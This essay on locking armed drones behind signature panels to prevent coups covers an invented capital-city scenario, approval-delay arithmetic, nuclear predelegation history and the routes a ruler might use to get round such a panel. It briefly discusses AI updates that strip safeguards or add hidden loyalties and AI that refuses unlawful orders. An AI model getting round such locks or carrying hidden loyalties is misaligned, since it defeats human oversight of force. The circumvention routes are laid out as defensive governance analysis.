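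In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more concrete scheme for slowing AI development in an emergency. Large-scale AI hardware would contain a chip that let it keep running only if it received signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. The same signatures would authorize every device, so the bodies could not keep one country's machines running while they stopped the rest.

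The useful part for armed drones is that permission expires automatically. A general cannot keep using a signed order for months, and an approver who changes his mind only has to withhold the next signature. This is close to how soldiers had to keep consenting as an operation went on. But one signature from a panel should not cover every machine, because the approvers need to distinguish between drones guarding a power station and drones surrounding a parliament.

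### An order for drones in a capital

The following example is an illustration. The country, its panel and all the times are invented.

Suppose gunmen attack the main railway station of a capital city at 14:00. The police have 60 armed drones in hangars around the city, locked until a nine-member panel approves their use. Three members are from the government, three are from the opposition, and three are retired judges chosen by lot. At least two members of each group must approve an order.

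**Drafting.** At 14:06 the duty commander, who is not an approver, fills in a form. It produces a single file, which the approvers' devices display in plain words and the drones read directly. The form has these parts:

| Part of the order | In this case | What each drone checks |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 12 drones, by serial number | Whether its own number is listed |
| Place | Within 2 km of the station | Its position |
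| Time | Until 16:00, with renewal every 30 minutes | Its clock and the last renewal |
| Officer in charge | A named inspector at the station | The inspector's signature on each command |
| Permitted force | Fire only at a target the inspector selects | Whether he has selected the target |
| Order number | 417 | Whether it has seen this number before |
| Aim | Protect people from the gunmen | Nothing |

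A drone can check a number, a position or a time against a stored value. It cannot check the purpose of the mission this way, so the approvers have to judge whether there really are gunmen and whether the drones would help.

**Signatures.** By 14:10 all nine approvers have the request, live video and a telephone line to an officer at the scene. Two of them notice that the 2 km circle includes the parliament. They refuse, and the commander reduces the circle to 400 metres. Three people had already signed the first version, but their signatures are not valid for the second, so they have to read the order again. At 14:27 the order has two approvals from each group.

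**Verification.** Every drone then checks the signatures itself against the nine public keys it stores, and applies the rule about groups. Separate signatures work better here than one joint signature because they show who approved the order. The drone also requires proof that the order has been entered in a register, with copies kept at a court and in the parliament. If any check fails, the weapon stays locked, although the drone may still fly and film.

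At 14:52 the gunmen escape in a van towards the government district. The drones can follow and film them, but their weapons lock 400 metres from the station. The commander asks for a second order allowing the drones to stop the van by force. This would change the mission from guarding a station to armed pursuit past the parliament, and this country's rules require eight approvals for that larger change. Only five members agree, so police officers chase the van in cars.

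**Expiry.** The panel renewed the first order at 14:57. At 15:27 the station is calm, so the panel lets the order expire and the drones fly back. Any three approvers could have stopped the operation earlier. Stopping should need fewer people than starting, because a wrongful attack may kill people, whereas the human police are still at work if the drones are wrongly stopped.

**Logging.** The register keeps both versions of the first order, the rejected request for a pursuit, each member's vote and reasons, and the drones' video. An inspector who never votes reviews the register within a week. Forethought similarly suggests that the American government keep full logs of its AI use as official records, and that a court or a congressional committee get an automatic warning when a system's behaviour looks suspicious.

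All of this assumes that the drones run the software that makes these checks and that the police have no other drones. Even so, the two refusals did some good, because the first removed the parliament from the order and the second stopped a limited emergency from widening. The drones also left their hangars nearly half an hour after the shooting started.

An AI trained to refuse unlawful orders could also check whether carrying out a signed order would be lawful. A drone might receive six valid signatures, detect unarmed members of parliament where the order described gunmen, and decline to fire. Davidson and colleagues recommend such training and want many independent groups to test it in a wide range of situations, including strange ones. Forethought lists open questions, such as which laws the AI should follow and how it should decide that an action probably breaks one. Requiring both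 the signatures and the AI's compliance is a stronger safeguard than either alone if they fail for different reasons. A ruler would have to bribe the approvers and also deceive the AI or tamper with its training. The safeguard would be much weaker if the same AI model flew the drones and summarized the evidence for the approvers.

### Whether a panel is too slow

Hegseth said "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" when he announced the new command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two days earlier, he had signed a memorandum on equipment for stopping hostile drones. In it, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and allowed provisional approvals while the paperwork continues. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send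 it to a central task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

The memorandum covers getting equipment to units, where approvals can take months, and doesn't change the rules for using the equipment. A panel's delay would last minutes. But the memorandum shows how an organization in a hurry can put pressure on approvers without removing any of them. If refusing requires a signed explanation and a referral to a higher level, while approving requires only a signature, tired people will tend to approve. A panel should ask for written reasons in both cases.

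The size of the panel is not the main cause of delay, because approvers can work at the same time. Suppose each takes *m* minutes on average to answer, all are willing, and answers come in at random (more exactly, the waiting times follow an exponential distribution). When *n* people are working, the first answer takes *m*/*n* minutes on average. The next takes *m*/(*n* − 1), since one fewer person is still working, and so on. The average wait for *k* approvals is therefore

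*m* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1))

Spare approvers save time as well as making the panel more reliable. With *m* = 10, a 2-of-2 rule takes 15 minutes on average, because the order has to wait for the slower person. A 5-of-9 rule takes about 7.5 minutes, because the order can go ahead without the four slowest people. The panel in the example, with two approvals from each of three groups, takes about 13.5 minutes, and a rule that all nine must approve takes about 28. If nobody can read an order in less than five minutes, every figure rises by five.

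Even 7.5 minutes is far too long to shoot down a missile. Directive 3000.09 already exempts supervised weapons that defend a place or a vehicle against incoming objects. A panel could likewise give standing authorization to machines that fire only at missiles and drones. This would do little to help a ruler take over, since he could not use them against a crowd or a parliament if the limit on targets held.

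On a battlefield, a panel could approve an operation and leave individual attacks to officers. By the earlier calculation, approving 1,000 strikes a day one at a time would need over 100 approvers. Grouping them into ten operations of 100 strikes each would require only 50 examinations a day under a 5-of-9 rule, so nine people could do them all and spend most of an hour on each. The approvers would know much less about each target, but they could still catch a change in the force's purpose, which is the decision that matters most for a coup.

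The objection is hardest to answer for police emergencies. In the station example, people might have died during the 27 minutes before the panel agreed. A shorter procedure could let two approvers from different groups release a few drones for 20 minutes, with the full panel deciding whether to continue. If any two of the nine approvers could act, the average wait at *m* = 10 would fall to about 2.4 minutes. Requiring them to come from different groups would make it slightly longer. But a ruler would need only two willing people to release the first drones, so these should be few and unable to arm near the parliament. A city that kept enough armed human officers would seldom need the shorter procedure.

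Delay is an advantage when an order is unlawful. In Seoul, Colonel Kim held up the helicopters for about 40 minutes, and the Assembly voted less than an hour and a half after they landed. Nobody knows whether that delay decided the outcome, but a ruler who has to surprise his opponents loses more from delay than one who can wait.

### Deadlock and attacks on the approvers

A panel might also fail to agree. If a panel of nine needs five approvals and gets fewer, the machines stay where they are. That is reasonable as long as human police and soldiers can act instead. If machines had replaced nearly all of them, a panel that withheld approval could leave a city without protection during a riot. This is a practical reason to keep a human army responsible for domestic uprisings, as Davidson and colleagues suggest. The panel would therefore work best in a country that still had many human police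 and soldiers, although such a country would also have the least need for it.

Rules that require everyone's consent are much more likely to fail by accident. If each of the three bodies in Buterin's proposal signed on time in 99% of weeks, all three would do so in about 97% of weeks, and the chance of missing at least one week in a year would be about 79%. Raising each body's reliability to 99.9% would reduce that chance to about 14%. That is probably still too high for weapons that have to work in a war, so a system with expiring permission needs spare signers or a grace period before it shuts down.

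An enemy might kill the approvers, cut their communications or break into their devices. Suppose an attack puts each approver out of reach with a probability of 20%. If all the members wanted to approve an order, a 5-of-9 panel could still do so 98% of the time. The panel with three groups could do so only 72% of the time, because losing two people from any one group blocks every order. If the probability were 50%, the figures would be 50% and 12.5%. The three-group panel is therefore easier for a foreign enemy to paralyse than the 5-of-9 panel, although it is the hardest for a ruler to capture.

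If the panel were drawn by lot from a large pool, reserves could replace members who did not answer within a few minutes, and an enemy would not know beforehand whom to attack. The members could live in different cities and use more than one communications network. Each replacement would have to come from the same group as the member they replaced, or an attack on the opposition's members would give their seats to other groups.

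Letting the threshold fall when approvers are missing is more dangerous. The force would stay usable after an attack, but a ruler could lower the threshold by cutting off the members he expected to refuse. The American proposals on nuclear first strikes have a similar weakness, since someone has to decide what counts as an enemy attack. A government could accept this risk for machines facing a foreign army and let them fight at the border under their officers alone. The threshold should not fall for machines in the capital, because that is where a ruler needs them to seize power.

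### Competition with states that have no panel

The remaining objection is that a country with such rules might lose to one without them. Forethought concedes in its article that some safeguards may slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting a democracy is of little use if it does not survive foreign competition. It therefore prefers rules that add real protection while reducing capability only slightly. Davidson and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push armed forces into deploying autonomous weapons before adequate safeguards exist.

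How much military advantage a country gives up depends on the rule. Geofencing at home hardly weakens it in a war abroad. A limit on how much one officer commands might make coordination somewhat harder, but armies of human troops already work under such a limit. Requiring approval for each operation adds minutes of delay, which might matter during a fast campaign but would hardly matter while preparing one. Requiring approval for every strike would be a serious handicap. The argument that panels put a country at a competitive disadvantage is therefore strong for the battlefield but weak for the capital, where no foreign army is fighting in normal times.

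Coded locks on nuclear weapons are a partly encouraging precedent. The United States fitted them during an arms race, over the objections of its Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the military later found its own uses for them. Officers might similarly come to value a system that stops an enemy from using a captured or hacked drone. But President Kennedy ordered the locks to control people below him, whereas a panel for AI forces would also have to control the president. Heads of state have less reason to want that, though they have good reason to want machines that refuse a rebellious colonel's orders.

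Legislatures would therefore probably have to impose the rule. The Senate's 2026 text shows that members of both parties will support limits on autonomous weapons, at least limits that don't restrict the commander-in-chief's power. Davidson and colleagues hope that even powerful people will accept stronger limits while they don't know who will control the machines, because any of them could be the victim of somebody else's coup. This seems more likely to work before a large robot force exists than after one person has taken command of it.

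## Ways round an intact panel

Even if a legislature has imposed such a rule, and the nine approvers are honest, well informed and hard to replace, a ruler whom they would refuse can look for a way to act without asking them. Yoon acted without the countersignatures he needed. That would not work with machines that check for signatures, but a ruler might still find an old approval that covers what he wants, or armed people and machines to which the rule does not apply.

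### Approval in advance

A panel tired of night calls might give standing authorization for police drones to respond to any armed attack on a government building. From then on, the police commander and whoever gives him orders would decide what counts as an armed attack.

American presidents gave their commanders this kind of authorization, called predelegation, for nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) describes how this happened, using declassified documents. In late 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved instructions that let the commanders of American forces in the Atlantic, in Europe and in Strategic Air Command retaliate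 if a Soviet attack killed the leaders in Washington.

Eisenhower tried to keep the permission narrow. He tightened the drafts himself and said that letting a local commander decide "would be getting pretty far out" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The authority lasted only until a commander could communicate with the president or a successor. An early draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (on the website The President and the Bomb), also limited the size and number of weapons to what was necessary and required commanders to report any use immediately.

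President Lyndon Johnson approved much the same instructions in March 1964. The table is based on the National Security Archive's account of a summary that his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote for him that September.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do | Duty to consult the president |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines about to attack the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | None |
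| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Order an attack on Soviet territory (Strategic Air Command) | Make every effort that did not endanger his command |
| Soviet attack on American forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory | The same |

Even this careful wording left large decisions to the commanders. The instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on major American forces abroad. In Burr's example, if the Soviet Union and its allies had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war. He would also have judged for himself whether there was time to reach the president.

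Bundy warned President Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force. He later ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe, and the instructions still applied four months after that, during the Cuban missile crisis. A commander who had the code and an advance authorization would have needed nothing more from Washington. In January 1963 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. Fourteen months later he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions.

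In 1968, Johnson's advisers found a worse problem in the standing orders for an attack in which the president died or disappeared. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one had attacked, or if the attack was conventional or accidental. "This was dangerous," Walt Rostow told Johnson, who changed the orders the next day. The earlier orders are hard to reconcile with Bundy's more restrained summary of 1964, and much of the text is still classified.

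The best countermeasure is to make the authorization expire. If Eisenhower's instructions had expired after a year, Kennedy would have had to renew them or let them lapse, and somebody might have noticed the orders about China before 1968. The authorization should also be public, because voters and Congress can't object to instructions they don't know about. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority, and he did not correct himself when Bundy suggested a statement.

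An expiry date works better against neglect than against a coup. Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours, so a ruler with a one-week authorization could carry out his whole plan the day after renewal. The scope of an authorization therefore matters more than its length. Permission to respond to "any armed attack on a government building" is dangerous even for a single night. A panel can also start renewing authorizations out of habit.

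### Orders too small for the panel

If the number of approvers rises with the size of the decision, as Forethought suggests, nine people don't have to debate every patrol. But a commander can then avoid the larger panel by splitting a big deployment into small orders. Suppose that orders for five drones or fewer need only the duty commander's signature. He can put 60 drones around the parliament by signing 12 orders, each with a routine reason such as guarding a bridge.

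A plan split into separate orders is harder to hide when humans carry it out, because the officers involved may talk to one another. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, told 80,000 Hours that armies have squads, platoons and companies mainly because human cognition is limited, and one commander could not give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. He expects AI to bring dramatic change in command and control rather than in the drones. If one person with an AI planner could issue hundreds of small orders that fitted together, nobody else would need to know the plan.

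A cumulative limit closes most of this gap. Let A be the number of drones already armed under small orders, a the number in a new order, and L the limit. The new order can go ahead without the panel only if

A + a ≤ L

With L = 5, the commander's second order for five drones goes to the panel. Each drone receives only its own order, so a central register has to keep a single count for the police, the army and the border guard. Otherwise a ruler could use each agency's allowance separately.

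The count misses whatever its categories leave out. In Seoul the police sealed the Assembly while soldiers took phones at the election commission, and a register of armed drones would have missed both. Forethought makes a similar point about the misuse of AI systems, which may look like ordinary legal work in any one session and become visible only over many. It recommends that reviewers study logs for patterns, taking into account each user's role and duties. It adds that later review helps mainly when a plotter needs many harmful answers, and that with military systems one might be enough. A low limit also has a drawback, since it would send a good deal of routine policing back to the panel.

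### Emergencies and successors

Even if the number of approvals required in the capital is never lowered, a ruler can try to change who counts as an approver. Emergency plans name deputies for people who are dead or out of reach, and those plans may not match the law.

For example, according to notes from a meeting between Johnson and the Joint Chiefs on 4 March 1964, the vice president would take charge if commanders could not reach the president, and if there was no vice president, "then the power is in McNamara's hands". The United States had no vice president at the time, because Johnson had succeeded Kennedy. The next in line was the Speaker of the House, an elected politician, rather than McNamara, a member of the cabinet. Burr explains that Johnson and his advisers assumed that authority over nuclear weapons belonged to the president and the defense secretary. Nothing suggests that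 they meant to cheat the Speaker, but in a war the commanders would presumably have followed the plan they had. Drones would follow theirs even more literally, because they would accept anyone whose public key was on the stored list as a lawful successor.

A ruler could exploit such a list by announcing that several approvers were missing and letting deputies he had chosen replace them. He might also create the emergency himself. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state secretly launches a cyber attack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers.

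Both decisions should therefore belong to someone else. A court or the remaining approvers could declare the emergency, which could lapse after a day unless parliament renewed it. The bodies that appoint the approvers could publish the names of deputies in advance, and a deputy's key would work only after members of another group had confirmed that the approver was out of reach. In peacetime, inspectors should compare the list in the machines with the law.

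These rules depend on some of the right people surviving, and they offer little protection when a real emergency happens to suit the ruler, because honest approvers would agree that the emergency existed.

### The people who maintain the lock

A signature restrains a drone only if the drone's software checks for one, so anyone who can change that software can remove the check. The change can look like routine work, because locks need maintenance and new codes. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* mentions that designers of nuclear locks needed a way to change the codes after a crisis in which the president had authorized some weapons and then stood them down. Forethought warns that an update to an AI system already in wide use could remove its safeguards or add a hidden loyalty.

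The panel should therefore have to approve any change to the checking software, its keys or its rules, by more votes than an ordinary order needs. Few approvers could read the code themselves, so the panel would need its own reviewers from outside both the ministry and the company that wrote the code.

The lock should also be separate from the AI that flies the drone. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that designers have to build human authority into the system, not just put a person somewhere in the chain. One of its requirements is that an AI model's output cannot directly trigger the use of force. If one company made the drone, another the AI and a third the lock, a disloyal AI supplier could not release the weapons by itself.

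But having several suppliers can also help the ruler. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours, with limits that Firstpost called similar on paper but different in how the company would enforce them. A customer with several suppliers can go to the next one when the first objects, much as Nixon went from Richardson to Bork. Separate suppliers are a safeguard only if the machine needs a part from each of them to work.

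Inspectors can look for unauthorized changes to a file by checking its digital fingerprint, a short number computed from the file. The number changes if anyone alters the file. Forethought suggests storing the fingerprints of AI models in several safe places and checking regularly that the models still match them. The same method would work for the lock's software. If a ruler has altered 30 of a country's 600 drones and inspectors check 60 at random, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one altered drone. If he has altered only ten, the chance falls to 65%.

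Inspectors would need their own equipment, because an altered drone could report the old fingerprint. A clean result would also apply only to the day of the inspection. The ruler's mechanics have the drones for the rest of the year, so the panel would depend on some of them being willing to report any order to tamper.

### A second force

A ruler who cannot use the locked drones might use armed people or machines without the lock. Rulers did this long before AI by keeping a guard separate from the ordinary army. *The Deepest Check to Despotism* (Jordan 2014) argues that despots often recruited such guards from foreigners or minorities, who would be loyal to their paymaster rather than to the public. Its best-known example is the Swiss Guards of the Bourbon kings of France.

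The French Revolution tested the idea. In July 1789 many soldiers of the French Guards, recruited from the king's own subjects, joined the crowd that took the Bastille. On 10 August 1792, when insurgents attacked the Tuileries palace in Paris, many of the National Guardsmen posted there left or changed sides. The foreign soldiers of the Swiss Guards stayed and fired on the attackers, but there were too few of them to hold the palace, and several hundred died.

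Drones could remove that limit on numbers. DroneXL (2026) reported that early in the year the Chinese army had demonstrated one operator controlling 200 drones. At that rate ten operators could control 2,000, roughly the number of soldiers and police at the Assembly in Seoul. Flying drones in a demonstration is much easier than seizing a parliament, so the comparison overstates what the drones could do. Still, according to The Decoder, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears there may be too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army, so that a handful of people could use it without anyone else's cooperation.

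The second force can be small if nobody intervenes. Forethought cites coups by 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. It suggests that a head of state could build a personal guard of machines by abusing procurement procedures, and notes that some American defence projects already get less oversight than usual. A company with many robot factories could also convert them to make weapons.

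Public inventories are the best defence. A government would list every armed machine it owns, with its location, the agency in charge and the lock it carries, and parliament would refuse to pay for anything not on the list. The lock requirement should apply to every agency, including the president's own guards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats an earlier call by Simmons-Edler and colleagues for more transparency and oversight of planned and deployed autonomous weapons. Forethought would extend oversight to any factory that could quickly switch to making such weapons, whatever its stated purpose.

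An inventory of machines contains only what officials choose to declare, and a complete public list would help foreign enemies. A government could publish totals and show the details to an all-party committee with its own inspectors. Civilian robots would still be hard to classify, so inspectors might do better to count ammunition and explosives, which warehouse robots don't use. An inventory of machines would also not cover a few dozen loyal men with rifles.

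### Threats against the approvers

If the approvers live in the capital, the ruler's guards can reach them. The guards might obtain an approver's signature by threatening the approver's children. Killing an approver does not produce a signature, but the deputy who takes over may be friendlier to the ruler.

Some approvers could live beyond the ruler's reach, for example in another country. Under a 5-of-9 rule he needs five signatures, so five approvers must be out of his reach to leave him one short. In general, blocking him under a k-of-n rule takes n − k + 1 approvers out of reach. If the panel has three groups of three and needs two approvals from each, two are enough if they belong to the same group.

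In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain each promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* reports that by early 1946 the two governments had reduced this requirement to prior consultation, and that a new arrangement voided the agreement in 1948. In December 1950 Truman told the British prime minister only that he wished to keep him informed. Britain had no physical control over the American bombs, so its veto lasted only as long as Washington was willing to honour it. A foreign approver whose key the machines required would be in a stronger position, at least until someone altered the machines to work without that key.

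Few countries would want foreigners to decide when their police may use force, and a foreign government could use its veto for its own purposes. Citizens living abroad, such as retired judges, would be easier to accept, but the ruler could threaten any relatives they have at home. The approvers' devices could also accept a second PIN, for use under duress, that produces an invalid signature and alerts a court. This would gain time only until the ruler noticed that the drones had not moved.

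### Keys and weapons

The most basic objection to a panel is that its approvers, unlike soldiers, have keys but no weapons. A ruler needs other armed people to overcome a brigade that refuses an order, but a few policemen can arrest nine approvers.

American governments used to control nuclear weapons by deciding who physically had them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the bombs to a civilian commission, so the armed forces had none to use. According to The President and the Bomb, Truman never let them hold more than nine complete weapons, and those only from 1951. When Eisenhower left office in 1961, the stockpile exceeded 18,000 and the military held about 90% of it. New weapon designs and the wish for a quick response had made separate storage impractical. A country with armed drones could try something similar by having parliament's own guards store the ammunition. This would put armed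 people on the approvers' side, though the demand for readiness would probably weaken the separation over time, as it did in the United States.

The reply to the objection is that the machines stay idle without approval, so nobody has to fight them. A rebellious brigade must hold out against attack, but approvers only have to keep withholding their signatures. If a ruler storms their offices, the drones are still locked in their hangars. Refusal therefore carries less risk of civil war than a mutiny does. Governments may also find this kind of lock easier to accept than a robot that judges orders for itself, because waiting for human signatures fits their promise of human control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'I'm afraid I can't do that'* points out that governments defend military AI with that promise, and that a machine with the power to refuse orders conflicts with it.

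The reply depends first on a lock that works even against the machine's owner. A nuclear weapon that disables itself until the factory repairs it can defeat a thief, but a head of state may control the factory. The lock would only delay him until his engineers replaced it. He would need their consent for that work, though he might not need it if AI systems could do the engineering.

For a refusal to stop the machines, they must also be idle when the crisis begins. If drones were already patrolling around the parliament under a standing authorization, the approvers would have no approval to withhold until that authorization expired or they revoked it.

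Finally, the panel can stop a ruler only if the ruler needs the machines. Sixty loyal gunmen could walk into the parliament while every drone in the country stayed locked. Locked drones could not defend the building, as soldiers who refused to join the gunmen could have, and the approvers who might release the drones could already be under arrest. The panel could authorize the drones in advance to defend the parliament against any armed group, but somebody would then have to tell them which side was attacking.
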